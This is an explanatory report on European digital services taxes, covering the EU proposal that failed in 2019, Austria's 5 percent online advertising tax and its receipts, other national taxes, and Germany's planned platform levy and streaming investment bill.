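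In the Commission's survey, 14 of 21 national tax authorities chose taxing profits based on a digital presence as the best long-term solution, while 10 of 21 chose a revenue tax as the best temporary one. Finance ministers decided in spring 2018 to work on the revenue tax first, but they never agreed on either proposal. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still listed the profit proposal as "Ongoing" in 2026 (*Procedure 2018/0072/CNS COM (2018) 147*).

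### German hesitation under Scholz

Germany's finance minister in 2018 was Olaf Scholz of the SPD, which had campaigned the year before for higher taxes on large internet companies. In September the newspaper Bild, citing a confidential ministry paper, reported that Scholz had dropped the idea because "demonization" of the companies was not productive. The ministry denied it (The Daily Star, *Germany still aims for 'fair taxation' of internet companies*). A few days later, Scholz told reporters in Vienna that the plan needed a thorough debate but that an agreement by the end of the year was still possible (Guarascio and Thomas, 2018, *Germany cautious on EU tech tax as France adds 'sunset clause'*).

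Scholz set out his conditions at a meeting of EU finance ministers on 6 November. He wanted the tax to apply only if countries had not reached a global agreement by the summer of 2020. He also wanted to exclude data sales and the internet of things (everyday devices and machines that exchange data online). According to The Asian Age's *Germany says EU should revise, delay digital tax plan*, including them could have led to a tax on German carmakers.

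The draft gave carmakers only slight reason to worry. They would easily have passed the worldwide revenue threshold, and selling data on how drivers use the software in their cars might have counted as a taxed service. But the Commission had excluded sensor data, which makes up much of what a car records, and a carmaker would have owed the tax only if its taxable revenue in the EU exceeded 50 million euros a year.

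The other German fear was about exports. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, warned that an exporting country could quickly lose tax revenue if states outside Europe adopted similar rules. Lutz Lienenkämper, then finance minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, feared that India and China could use such a tax against German cars. *EU's digital service tax faces backlash*, published by the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, quotes him.

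The Commission's draft excluded companies selling their own goods, so a country that copied it unchanged could not have taxed car imports. The concern makes more sense as one about the principle behind the tax. If Germany claimed part of the income of foreign companies because their users are German, it would find it harder to object when China claimed part of Volkswagen's profit because the buyers are Chinese. Germany had more to lose from such claims than most EU countries because of its large car exports.

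### The Franco-German text of December 2018

France was the tax's strongest supporter and needed Germany's backing. On 5 November its finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that the two governments had still not found a solution, according to Agence Europe's *Still no Franco-German agreement on taxing Internet giants*. Austria, which then chaired the ministers' meetings, tried to win over the doubters by proposing to delay the tax until 2022 and end it once there was a global agreement. Simmons & Simmons' *Franco-German joint declaration on an EU digital services tax* (2018) adds that companies could have deducted the tax from their profits.

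When the ministers met on 4 December, a number of countries still rejected the Austrian text "for political reasons as a matter of principle", according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2018). The ministers turned instead to a statement that France and Germany had written overnight, according to Agence Europe's *Franco-German duo trying to save digital taxation with a very watered-down proposal*.

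The *Franco-German joint declaration on the taxation of digital companies and minimum taxation* proposed applying the 3 percent tax only to advertising. Ministers were to adopt the tax by March 2019, but it would take effect in 2021 only if there was no international solution by then. It would expire by 2025. Governments could introduce broader digital taxes of their own.

Germany got most of what Scholz had asked for. The tax no longer covered data sales, and there was time for the global talks to make it unnecessary. The change also exempted marketplaces, but Google and Facebook would still have paid tax on their advertising. Tax Journal's *ECOFIN scales back EU digital services tax plans* (2018), citing the Financial Times, reported that the change would halve the expected revenue of 5 billion euros a year.

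### The vetoes of March 2019

Officials spent the winter turning the declaration into a draft law. The Council of the EU's *Vorschlag für eine Richtlinie des Rates zum gemeinsamen System einer Digitalwerbesteuer* (2019) records that many governments supported it but that its narrower scope had caused new disagreements. Several governments disliked the omission of data sales, and the draft had to include a rule to stop companies from disguising advertising income as payment for data. Other governments wanted lower thresholds because fewer companies would now have enough taxable revenue to owe the tax.

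Several governments rejected any such tax and wanted to wait for the global talks at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Irish Times' *Ecofin ministers abandon EU wide digital tax plans* cites a French official who counted 23 member states in favour and only Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland against in principle, though a single veto could block the tax.

Ireland feared losing revenue. It has about 1 percent of the EU's population, so by a rough calculation, a tax divided among countries by number of users would have brought it around 50 million euros of the original 5 billion a year. But the Irish subsidiaries of American groups would have paid much of the tax to other countries and could have deducted it from their Irish profits. At Ireland's 12.5 percent tax rate, the state would have lost more than it gained if those deductions exceeded about 400 million euros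 a year.

The Nordic governments instead thought the tax could hold back innovation and provoke retaliation, according to Guarascio and Thomas. Some smaller countries also doubted that the low revenue would justify the cost, as Agence Europe's *Bruno Le Maire is now confident of OECD agreement by end 2019* reports. Narrowing the tax to advertising strengthened that objection, since it halved the revenue without removing any of the objections in principle.

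On 12 March 2019 Romania's finance minister, Eugen Teodorovici, who was chairing the talks, announced that there was no agreement. According to *EU ditches digital tax plan, to work for global reform* (Guarascio, 2019), ministers would seek a common position for a global reform by 2020 and return to a European tax if that reform was delayed.

The German government helped shrink the proposed tax on three kinds of service, but the smaller version still could not pass. Tomas Rudl, in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026), counts Germany among the countries that held up a digital tax in the past. However, Germany did not cast the deciding vote, and Scholz could not have removed the Irish and Nordic vetoes by himself even if he had been more enthusiastic.

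The Commission had proposed a common tax partly to stop governments from each creating their own. In 2018, ten member states were already doing so or planning to. After the proposal failed, more of them went ahead with national taxes. Schneemelcher warned in *Digitalsteuer in der EU* (May 2019) that the EU's internal market could fragment as a result. A proposal in the EU budget negotiations of November 2026 has the same rate, thresholds and three kinds of service as the Commission's 2018 proposal.

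## The digital taxes that Austria, France and other European countries collect

Austria has charged a 5 percent tax on large companies' revenue from online advertising since January 2020. France began taxing digital revenue in 2019, Italy and Britain in 2020, and Spain in 2021. According to the legal study *Die österreichische und die französische Digitalsteuer im Lichte des EU-Primärrechts*, the Austrian and French taxes closely follow the draft directive that EU finance ministers had failed to adopt. Höltschl, Inzinger and colleagues (2020) described the national taxes in *Die Besteuerung der digitalen Wirtschaft in Europa* as interim solutions until there was an international agreement. Austria is already budgeting for receipts from its tax in 2028.

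### What Austria taxes

The Austrian tax is narrower than the Commission's original proposal. It applies to banner advertising, search engine advertising and comparable services, according to *Digital Tax Act 2020*, the Austrian finance ministry's guide to the law. It does not cover marketplace fees, sales of user data or subscriptions, so an AI company that sells access to a chatbot does not owe the tax on those sales. If the company showed advertisements next to the chatbot's answers, it would probably owe the tax on that income once it was large enough.

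Austria has charged a levy on print, television, radio and poster advertising since 2000, but online advertising went untaxed until the digital tax. This gave the government a reason to choose advertising, because it could present the new tax as closing a gap between old and new media. Germany has no comparable older tax that an AI revenue tax could extend.

The gap has not closed completely. The advertising levy has no minimum company size like that of the digital tax, which applies only if a company meets both of these thresholds in a business year:

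- worldwide turnover of at least 750 million euros
- turnover of at least 25 million euros from online advertising in Austria

For a company in a multinational group, the group's turnover counts. An Austrian newspaper usually pays the old levy on its printed advertisements but no tax on its online ones.

The company that receives the customer's money for advertising owes the tax, even if the advertisement appears on someone else's website. It can first deduct what it pays to other online advertising companies outside its group. For example, an intermediary might receive 100,000 euros for a campaign and pass 80,000 to a large platform. The intermediary owes 5 percent of the remaining 20,000, or 1,000 euros, and the platform owes 4,000 euros on its share.

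The ministry's definition of an online advertising company includes the two size thresholds. Read literally, the definition prevents an intermediary from deducting money it passes to a small publisher, so the intermediary owes the full 5,000 euros on the same campaign. The small publisher is exempt, but the tax could still reduce what intermediaries are willing to pay it.

### How Austria locates an advertisement

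An advertisement counts as Austrian if it reaches a device with an Austrian IP address and its content and design are aimed at Austrian users, even if they are also aimed at others. Companies may locate the device by other methods instead of the IP address.

The second condition matters because Austria shares its language with a much larger neighbour. If someone in Vienna sees an advertisement for a German online shop that delivers to Austria, the display is taxable, but showing an advertisement for a plumber in Hamburg on the same device probably is not.

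Austria taxes the actual payment for advertising provided there, so its tax base reflects price differences that the Commission's count of displays would have ignored. But a company must then split the price of a campaign that covers several countries.

During the consultation on the bill, ISPA (2019), the association of Austrian internet providers, objected that an IP address does not reliably show where a device is and that many of the bill's legal terms were too vague. The first objection is correct for individual users, since anyone can use a service that gives their device a foreign address. It matters less for a tax on millions of ad displays, where only the total is important, unless the errors mostly go in one direction.

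### Filing and audits

Companies calculate the tax themselves each month and pay it by the 15th of the second month after, so January's tax is due on 15 March. Within three months of the end of their business year, they also file an annual return listing their worldwide turnover and their Austrian advertising revenue by type. Every company in a group that owes the tax needs its own tax number, and a company with no base in the EU or the wider European Economic Area must appoint a representative.

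Austria's tax office relies on companies' own figures and on audits for the digital tax, and does not normally issue an assessment, according to a parliamentary reply by Magnus Brunner, then finance minister (Brunner, 2024). By July 2024, the ministry had matched 71 tax numbers to the tax, 49 of them belonging to foreign companies that a separate office audits for VAT. Brunner reported only three cases in which an audit had taken place or was under way, and no outstanding claims for additional tax.

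This could mean that companies comply well or that the authorities have hardly checked, and three audits are too few to tell which. Auditors also depend on the platforms' own records of who saw which advertisement, as under the Commission's draft.

The returns themselves contain an oddity. For 2023, companies declared 2.13 billion euros of taxable advertising revenue, divided as follows:

| Type of advertising declared | Million euros | Share |
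|---|---|---|
| Search engine advertising | 32.3 | 1.5% |
| Banner advertising | 269.7 | 12.7% |
| Other | 1,826.1 | 85.8% |

The figure for search advertising is too low to reflect the size of that market. PPC Land's *86% of Austria's digital ad euros now leave the country*, reporting on an industry study by the Viennese firm Momentum, puts Google's search revenue from Austrian advertisers at just under 1 billion euros in 2025. Companies apparently declare most of their search advertising as "other". Austria loses no tax revenue from this, because the rate is the same for every type of advertising. But the same practice would be a serious problem for a tax that applied only to AI services, since companies could lower their bill by declaring revenue in a different category.

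### Receipts

*Digital (online) advertising tax*, published by the consultancy WTS in January 2020, put the expected yield of Austria's tax at 25 to 30 million euros a year. Austria collected more than that in the first year and about five times as much in 2025.

| Year | Digital tax (million euros) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 43.1 |
| 2021 | 80.2 |
| 2022 | 96.3 |
| 2023 | 103.3 |
| 2025 | 137.1 |
| 2026 (budgeted) | 140 |
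| 2027 (budgeted) | 160 |
| 2028 (budgeted) | 170 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Brunner. The 2025 figure comes from the Austrian court of audit (Rechnungshof Österreich), in its *Bundesrechnungsabschluss für das Jahr 2025* (2026), and the budgeted amounts come from the Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Teilheft Bundesvoranschlag 2028* (2026). The first year looks low partly because tax for November and December 2020 was not due until 2021. The tax on all of 2020's advertising came to 57.9 million euros.

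The rate has stayed at 5 percent, so the increase in receipts comes from growth in the advertising market. According to PPC Land, Austria's digital advertising market grew by 67 percent, from 1.94 billion euros in 2021 to 3.24 billion in 2025. Receipts rose by 71 percent over the same period.

The 2026 budget estimate already looks too low. Revenue from January to July was 95.6 million euros, up from 76.2 million a year earlier, according to the Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Entwicklung des Bundeshaushalts* (2026). By September the increase had reached about 21 million euros, MeinBezirk's *Sprudelnde Einnahmen* (2026) reports. Even if revenue in the last quarter only matched that of 2025, the year's total would be about 158 million.

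Austria's digital tax revenue goes into the state budget. The 137.1 million euros collected in 2025 made up only 0.11 percent of the federal government's gross tax receipts. Germany has about nine times as many inhabitants, so the same receipts per person would bring it roughly 1.2 billion euros a year, a useful sum for retraining programmes. But an AI revenue tax would have a different base, so the Austrian figures cannot be used to estimate how much it would raise.

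Revenue from the old advertising levy has meanwhile fallen, from about 106 million euros for 2019 to 94 million for 2023, the first year in which the digital tax raised more. Brunner saw no evidence that the digital tax had caused the decline. He attributed it to the general move of advertising to the internet and, in 2020, to the pandemic.

### Which companies pay in Austria

According to Brunner's reply, the most that any company owed in tax for 2023 was 53.5 million euros, half of the total. At the 5 percent rate, that company had about 1.07 billion euros of taxable advertising revenue in Austria. The largest amount was also at least half of the total in each of the three previous years.

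The median for 2023 was only 18,943 euros, which corresponds to taxable revenue of about 380,000 euros. A company at the 25 million euro threshold would owe 1.25 million, so the threshold probably applies to a whole group while each of its companies files separately. A large group may have one subsidiary that sells most of its advertising and several others that sell little. Dividing the total by the average gives 64 payers for 2023, so the number of groups must be smaller.

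Domestic firms pay very little of Austria's digital tax. According to PPC Land, the Momentum study attributes 98 percent of the tax revenue to large international platforms, which would leave about 2.7 million euros from all other companies in 2025. The 65 taxable companies had 2.74 billion euros of Austrian revenue that year, or 85 percent of the digital advertising market. All Austrian publishers and advertising marketers together had 265.9 million euros.

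The thresholds have therefore done what Austria wanted, but they would protect fewer domestic companies in Germany. Few Austrian companies sell online advertising on that scale, whereas Germany has several large industrial and software groups that have more than 750 million euros in worldwide turnover and may sell AI services.

The Austrian finance ministry has declined to publish a list of the companies that pay the tax. Outsiders can see that one taxpayer contributes half of the revenue, but they cannot check which one or whether a particular platform pays what its sales would suggest.

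### France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom

The other four taxes cover more than advertising. The table shows their main rules as first enacted, with rounded receipts for a recent year.

| | France | Italy | Spain | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2019 | January 2020 | January 2021 | April 2020 |
| Rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Taxed services | Targeted advertising, sale of user data for advertising, platforms | Targeted advertising, platforms, user data | Targeted advertising, platforms, user data | Search engines, social media, marketplaces |
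| Worldwide threshold | €750 million from taxed services | €750 million from all business | €750 million from all business | £500 million from taxed services |
| Domestic threshold | €25 million | €5.5 million | €3 million | £25 million |
| Receipts | About €750 million (2024) | About €450 million (2024) | About €300 million (2023) | About £800 million (2024–25) |

Italy and Spain count all revenue towards the worldwide threshold, as the Commission's draft did. An industrial group with an online marketplace would exceed the French or British threshold only if the marketplace itself were very large. A German AI revenue tax that followed the French approach would spare carmakers and machine builders that sell some AI software, but one that followed the Italian approach would not.

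Italy abolished its domestic threshold from 2025. A group above the worldwide threshold now owes the tax on its first euro of taxable Italian revenue. This brings in companies that may have to build a system for counting Italian users even though they owe only a few thousand euros.

In France, members of parliament tried to raise the digital tax rate in the autumn of 2025. The finance committee of the National Assembly voted for 15 percent. The government warned of American retaliation, and in October the full Assembly settled on 6 percent and raised the worldwide revenue threshold to 2 billion euros. In November the Assembly rejected the whole revenue part of the budget bill, so the bill went to the Senate without the increase.

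The British tax has two features that the Commission's draft lacked. The first 25 million pounds of taxable revenue are exempt, so a company that just exceeds the threshold owes very little. Companies can also choose an alternative calculation, which replaces the 2 percent rate with 0.8 times the operating margin on the taxed activity and lowers the tax when that margin is below 2.5 percent. With 100 million pounds of revenue above the allowance and a margin of 1 percent, a company owes 800,000 pounds instead of 2 million. It owes nothing if the activity makes a loss.

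The alternative calculation removes the main objection to taxing gross revenue, which is that the tax hits companies without profits hardest. But in a German AI revenue tax, it would spare the largest suppliers if they make losses, as OpenAI did in 2025, and that would defeat the tax's purpose.

Britain's digital services tax raised 358 million pounds in its first year, about 30 percent more than forecast, according to a 2022 review by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament. Eighteen groups paid the tax, and five of them contributed around 90 percent of the revenue. As in Austria, the authorities had few taxpayers to supervise, but a change in one group's business or accounting could noticeably affect the total.

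### Who bears the cost

Several platforms have openly added the taxes to their customers' bills. In November 2020 Google introduced a surcharge of 5 percent on advertisements shown in Austria and 2 percent on those shown in Britain. It added 2 percent in France and Spain the following year. Amazon raised the commission it charges sellers by 3 percent in France in October 2019 and by 2 percent in Britain in September 2020.

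An Austrian shop that buys 1,000 euros of advertising from Google pays 1,050 euros with the surcharge. If the tax also applies to the surcharge, Google owes 52.50 euros and keeps 997.50, which is 2.50 less than before the tax. The shop has then covered about 95 percent of the tax. In France, where the surcharge was lower than the 3 percent tax rate, the same calculation gives about 65 percent.

This calculation assumes that the shop buys as much advertising as before, but it may buy less. If its budget is fixed at 1,000 euros including the surcharge, it buys about 952 euros of advertising. Google still receives 1,000 euros, owes 50 in tax and keeps 950, so the whole tax comes out of its revenue.

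The effect on the shop then depends on ad prices. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so if all advertisers reduce their bids, prices fall and the shop may get as many clicks as before. If prices do not fall, it gets fewer. A 5 percent surcharge on an invoice shows that Google wanted its customers to pay, but not which of these outcomes followed.

Data on actual prices would settle the matter, but the Austrian tax returns contain none. When members of parliament asked the finance ministry about the tax's effects, Brunner replied that the available data did not show whether advertising prices had risen. A convincing study would compare prices in Austria with those in a similar country without such a tax, such as Germany, before and after 2020. The pandemic disrupted advertising that year, which makes even this comparison difficult.

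Amazon's commissions are easier to interpret because Amazon sets them. In France, a 15 percent commission rose to 15.45 percent, which adds 45 cents on a sale of 100 euros. Amazon's tax on that commission is about 46 cents, so the increase covers almost all of it. The seller can accept a lower profit or raise the price by less than half a percent, which researchers would struggle to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

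The increase also put the smaller, independent sellers who depend on Amazon's website at a slight disadvantage in competing with Amazon. They faced the higher commission, while Amazon owed no tax on its own retail sales.

The best-known estimate of who bears the cost of the French tax is a forecast made before the tax became law. The Deloitte law firm Taj predicted that consumers would bear 55 percent of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent and the large internet companies 5 percent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the lobby that also paid for the Copenhagen Economics study, commissioned the forecast. The result depends largely on the economic model's assumptions about how strongly customers react to prices. Amazon's later behaviour fits the prediction that platforms would try to avoid the cost, but does not confirm the predicted split between consumers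 and businesses.

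## Germany's planned levy on online platforms

In 2025, Germany's governing parties agreed to examine a national levy on online platforms that use media content. By December 2026, the government had not published even an outline. Meanwhile, Wolfram Weimer, the culture commissioner in charge of the levy, got a different measure to parliament that would require streaming services to invest 8 percent of their German revenue in European films and series.

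### The coalition's promise and Weimer's 10 percent

In its chapter on culture and media, the coalition agreement promises to examine a levy and says the proceeds should benefit Germany as a media location. Trautvetter (2025) notes in *Die Digitalabgabe*, a study for the SPD-affiliated Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that the agreement's only other commitment on taxing digital companies is to the global minimum tax.

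In an interview with the magazine Stern in late May 2025, Weimer spoke of the levy under examination as if it were already planned. He called a rate of 10 percent "moderate and legitimate", according to Bloomberg Tax's *German Minister Eyes New Digital Tax as US Prepares Pushback* (2025). He argued that the large American technology companies do billions in business in Germany at very high margins and benefit enormously from the country's media and cultural content. He also accused platform operators of "cunning tax evasion", as Cyprus Mail's *Germany seeks to levy 10 per cent tax on online platforms* (2025) reports. He said his office was drafting a bill but also seeking talks with the platforms about alternatives such as voluntary contributions.

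Reuters noted that Weimer had not said whether the 10 percent levy would apply to revenue or profit. For a company with a 30 percent profit margin, 10 percent of revenue is a third of profit. Weimer later hinted in interviews and talk shows that he wanted to follow Austria's tax on online advertising, which would mean taxing revenue, according to a parliamentary question from the Greens that the federal government answered in August (Bundesregierung, 2025).

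Wildberger's digital ministry responded to Weimer the day after the interview appeared, saying that any levy on platforms would have to be internationally coordinated and must not raise prices for consumers. Neither condition appears in the reports of Wildberger's own call for an AI revenue tax 17 months later.

### A levy, a tax or a "Plattform-Soli"

Weimer calls his idea a "Plattform-Soli", after the popular name for the solidarity surcharge on German income and corporation tax. The comparison is loose, because the surcharge is a tax whose revenue goes into the general federal budget, while the money from the platforms is supposed to go to the media.

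The coalition agreement uses the word *Abgabe*, or levy. In German law, this term covers taxes, fees, social contributions and special levies, according to *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. The agreement therefore left the legal form open. The government told the Greens that it was examining both a tax and a special levy. A special levy is charged to a defined group and goes into a separate fund for a task for which that group is responsible.

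Weimer's argument suits a special levy better than a tax. If platforms profit from German journalism and take the advertising that used to finance it, those who pay the levy at least have a link to its purpose. According to Trautvetter, German newspapers' annual advertising income, in print and online, has fallen below 7 billion euros, a decline that almost mirrors the growth in online advertising. Companies whose chatbots use newspaper articles to answer questions also profit from media content, but a levy on advertising would not cover their subscription revenue.

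EU copyright law already gives press publishers the right to demand payment when online services use their articles. The government regards this right and the levy as separate, so publishers could in principle benefit from both.

### Who would pay and how much

A levy on the Austrian model would mainly affect Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. According to Trautvetter's figures, advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue and about 80 percent of Alphabet's, but less than 10 percent of Amazon's. The levy would not cover Amazon's marketplace and cloud business or most of Microsoft's services.

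Trautvetter estimated the yield by scaling up Austria's receipts, about 100 million euros at a rate of 5 percent, to the German advertising market. This gave just under 1 billion euros a year, or almost 2 billion at Weimer's 10 percent.

The higher figure looks too optimistic. The same study cites an industry estimate of about 14 billion euros for all digital advertising in Germany in 2024, and 10 percent of that would be only 1.4 billion. If large platforms held 85 percent of the market, as they did in Austria in 2025, the levy would raise about 1.2 billion. The industry estimate may miss some of the platforms' sales, which would explain part of the gap. Both calculations assume companies would advertise as much as before.

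The digital ministry's condition about consumer prices would be hard to guarantee. Trautvetter cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of companies said they passed the cost of digital taxes on to business partners, while 28 percent bore it themselves. He also cites a 2025 finding by Langenmayr and Muddasani that Amazon had passed much of the cost on to sellers, and the sellers to their customers, though not in every country. That finding concerns marketplace fees. Large advertisers such as Procter & Gamble and the supermarket chain Rewe would be the first to notice an advertising levy.

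Trautvetter sees an advantage if advertising on Google and Facebook becomes more expensive, because newspapers and smaller platforms can then compete more easily for the same budgets. But the more advertisers switch to them, the less the levy raises for the media fund.

The industry association BVDW is more worried about the small companies that depend on online advertising to find customers. Its *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) also warns that a broad definition of platforms could cover media companies themselves. This is a serious problem because publishers with large websites also sell advertising next to media content.

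### The missing key-points paper

In August 2025 the government said its work on the levy was at an early stage. Weimer was leading it and the finance ministry was involved, but they had not settled the rate, the base, a threshold or the definition of an online platform. The government said it could not estimate the revenue without these. It also reported no voluntary agreement with the platforms.

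Australia's experience suggests that voluntary payments need to be backed by a credible threat. A 2021 law requires platforms to negotiate licence payments with news companies, and Google and Meta then signed more than 30 contracts. They pay over 100 million euros, according to Trautvetter. That is about as much as Austria's digital tax raised, although Australia's advertising market is roughly three times as large.

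Weimer announced a key-points paper, which usually precedes a bill, for autumn 2025. It had still not appeared on 19 November 2026, when Turki reported that Weimer had hoped as recently as the summer to start the project before the end of the year. In early December, a spokeswoman for Weimer declined to give details of the levy because the review and the talks within the government were continuing, according to *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*.

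In a resolution of 19 December 2025, the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the state governments, called for a bill soon and preferred a special levy to a tax. The levy would apply only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the size that the EU's Digital Services Act classes as "very large". The money would support media diversity, above all local and regional media.

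The Bundesrat's proposal is the most specific official description of the levy so far. The EU already classifies services by the threshold it uses, so Germany could determine who owes the levy without examining company accounts and would need them only to calculate the amount. But the Bundesrat did not propose a rate or say which revenue should count.

The parties also disagree on whether to introduce a levy at all and what form it should take. Turki reports that, according to Weimer, the Social Democrats want a classic digital tax and the CSU would prefer nothing at all. The SPD-led finance ministry would normally handle a classic digital tax, and the revenue would not have to go to the media. Reiche was not alone in the CDU in opposing Weimer's proposal, as heise found few supporters of it in either conservative party.

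### What the streaming bill requires

The cabinet adopted Weimer's streaming bill on 27 May 2026 and sent it to the Bundestag on 2 September. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung europäischer audiovisueller Werke durch eine Investitionsverpflichtung* (2026) requires commercial on-demand services that charge a flat subscription or show advertising to invest at least 8 percent of their net German revenue in European works each year, based on revenue from the year before last. Public broadcasters must instead invest 8 percent of the programme costs of their online media libraries, because they are funded mainly by a household fee.

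The bill also specifies what kinds of work the money must support. The table shows the requirements for a service with 500 million euros of relevant revenue, which would have to invest 40 million euros.

| Requirement | Share of the obligation | Amount (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Production of new works | at least 60% | 24 |
| Works with German as the original language | at least 80% | 32 |
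| Works by independent producers | at least 70% | 28 |

The categories overlap, so a new German series from an independent producer counts towards all three. Cinema films and children's films count one and a half times towards the quota for new works. The bill also limits how long a service can keep the rights to an independent producer's work, so that producers can build their own catalogues.

A service can avoid these detailed rules if it commits to investing at least 12 percent and reaches an agreement with one or more producers' associations that also covers rights. The service in the example would then invest 60 million euros and have more freedom in how it spends the money.

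Services are exempt if their net annual revenue is below 10 million euros or if films and series make up less than 2 percent of what they offer. For new services, the obligation begins two years after they enter the German market. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg*, expects the bill to cover about eleven providers.

The German film funding agency, the Filmförderungsanstalt, would check the companies' confidential revenue figures and proof of investment, and could charge a compensatory levy to any service that invests too little. The administration would be cheap, since the government expects to need at most five additional posts, three of them only from 2029, apart from staff to set up the system in the first year.

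An 8 percent investment obligation costs a company much less than an 8 percent tax, because the company keeps the films or rights it has paid for and would have bought some European works anyway. A service that already spends 6 percent of its revenue on qualifying works has to invest only another 2 percent. The government therefore expects no increase in subscription prices.

### How the bill locates revenue in Germany

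The bill applies to services aimed at users in Germany, wherever the provider is based, so running a service through an Irish or Dutch subsidiary does not exempt it. A service meets this test if its advertising targets consumers in Germany and its main language is German, or if its content and the commercial messages within it specifically address users in Germany.

The relevant revenue is everything the on-demand service earns in Germany, after discounts and excluding VAT. Calculating this revenue for subscriptions is simpler than counting advertisements on devices, because the provider already needs to know each customer's country to charge the right VAT. Sellers of chatbot subscriptions have the same information.

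Dividing revenue by content is more difficult. Revenue does not count if it comes from news, sport, computer games, pornography or programmes that a provider makes with its own staff and equipment. If a subscriber pays 15 euros a month for films and football together, the company and the agency must settle how much of that is for the football. An AI revenue tax would raise a similar question whenever a company sells an AI assistant as part of a larger software package.

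### The European Commission's objections

Article 13(2) of the EU's audiovisual media directive gives the bill a legal basis. It lets member states demand investment even from services established in another member state, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. Such a rule must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. France has required streaming services to put at least 20 percent of their French revenue into production since 2021.

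Germany notified the Commission of the bill on 22 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Act on the promotion of European audiovisual works* (2026), an entry in its database of draft national rules. In its reply, which became public in September, the Commission accepted investment obligations in principle but found fault with the German version. Rudl reports four main objections:

- The bill seems to aim more at helping Germany's production industry than at cultural and linguistic diversity, which is the purpose that would justify restricting services from other member states.
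- It must leave companies enough freedom to organise their own investment and their use of the results.
- It does not distinguish well enough between providers, and it apparently leaves out traditional television channels.
- Germany has not supported the size of the obligation with enough evidence and market data.

The federal government made the first objection easy to raise when it announced, in its press release *Bundeskabinett beschließt Investitionsverpflichtung für Mediendienste* (2026), that services would have to invest 8 percent of their revenue in Germany as a film location. The bill refers to European works, but its stated aims include strengthening German production, and four fifths of the money must go to works in German. A language quota can serve cultural diversity, as France's does, so the Bundestag may be able to keep this one with a better justification.

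The objection about television follows from the bill's scope. Broadcasters owe the 8 percent only on their on-demand services, while a company like Netflix owes it on nearly all its German business. A broadcaster with a small streaming service therefore owes much less relative to its size.

The 8 percent also looks like a political compromise, with no obvious calculation behind it. Producers had wanted 20 to 25 percent, according to Politik & Kultur's *Unterstützung für Filmproduktionen*. The producers' association Produktionsallianz (2026) complained that 8 percent was far below the level in comparable European markets, while the digital association Bitkom (2026) said the proposed quota was well above a European average of about 6 percent. Both can be right, since the average includes many smaller countries with low obligations. The Commission is asking for evidence that 8 percent is the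 right amount.

Rudl thinks the Bundestag will have to change the bill considerably. That could make it difficult to start on 1 January 2027. In July, Blaney (2026) gave that as a possible start date in *Streaming execs and producers debate likely German investment obligation*.

### Why the streaming bill moved ahead

*Media and film policy highlights of the German coalition agreement 2025*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a requirement for streaming services to reinvest part of their German revenue, but only a plan to examine the platform levy. The coalition parties had therefore accepted the reinvestment requirement in principle, but not the levy.

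There were still delays. The SPD's parliamentary group accused Weimer of offering vague declarations of intent instead of binding rules. Money for film subsidies changed the negotiations. Weimer and Björn Böhning, a state secretary in the finance ministry, agreed to link an increase in film funding to the investment obligation. Politik & Kultur could not find this link in the coalition agreement. The industry needed a quick result because it feared a wave of insolvencies without the funding.

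On 5 February 2026 the coalition settled the dispute and released the higher funding, according to the documentary makers' association AG DOK (2026). The option of a separate agreement helped the partners agree. The SPD got its statutory obligation, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Investitionspakt für den Filmstandort Deutschland kommt* announced, and companies willing to invest more could negotiate. When the cabinet adopted the bill in May, Weimer said that his "film booster" was starting with 250 million euros.

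The platform levy has had no such bargain. Its supporters have nothing to offer that the CSU or Reiche wants, and no deadline forces a decision. Weimer could cite Article 13(2) and other countries' laws when he defended the streaming bill, but no EU provision expressly allows the platform levy.

American opposition alone does not explain the difference. Bitkom (2025) warned that a digital levy could provoke countermeasures from the United States, but American companies also dislike the streaming bill, and the government went ahead with it anyway. According to Blaney, an Amazon representative said in Munich that the company was struggling to understand why the law was necessary at all. CCIA's *Germany's Barriers to U.S. Digital Services Suppliers* (2026), a list of complaints by the American technology lobby, also includes the investment obligation.

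The smaller sums probably helped. Germans spent about 3.5 billion euros on digital home video in 2025, according to figures Rudl cites, and 8 percent of that is roughly 280 million euros. The actual obligation would differ, because the 3.5 billion includes single rentals and leaves out advertising income. Still, the platform levy would take several times as much, from companies that would get nothing in return.

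The government would then have to distribute the money. Someone would have to decide which newspapers and broadcasters the media fund supports, without giving politicians influence over the press, whereas streaming services choose which films they finance. The Bundesrat wants the states' media authorities to run the scheme and insists that the federal government agree on the levy and its use with the states.

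## The EU budget negotiations and the 3 percent tax proposed in November 2026

António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed on 21 November 2026 that the EU revive the digital services tax its finance ministers had abandoned in 2019. The revenue would now go to the EU budget instead of national treasuries. The tax is part of the draft compromise on EU spending from 2028 to 2034 that Costa presented at a press conference, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). The heads of state and government discussed the draft on 26 November but did not reach an agreement.

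### Own resources and the debt from the pandemic

The EU currently has four own resources:

- customs duties on goods from outside the EU, of which the collecting country keeps a quarter for its costs
- a contribution based on each country's VAT
- a contribution of 80 cents per kilogram of plastic packaging that a country does not recycle
- a contribution in proportion to each country's gross national income (GNI), the income that its residents and companies earn

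The GNI contribution is the largest revenue source and covers whatever the other three do not, because the EU may not plan a deficit. If spending stays the same, an extra billion euros from a new source therefore lowers the member states' GNI contributions by a billion. Germany accounts for about 24 percent of the EU's economic output, so it would save roughly 240 million euros, leaving aside rebates.

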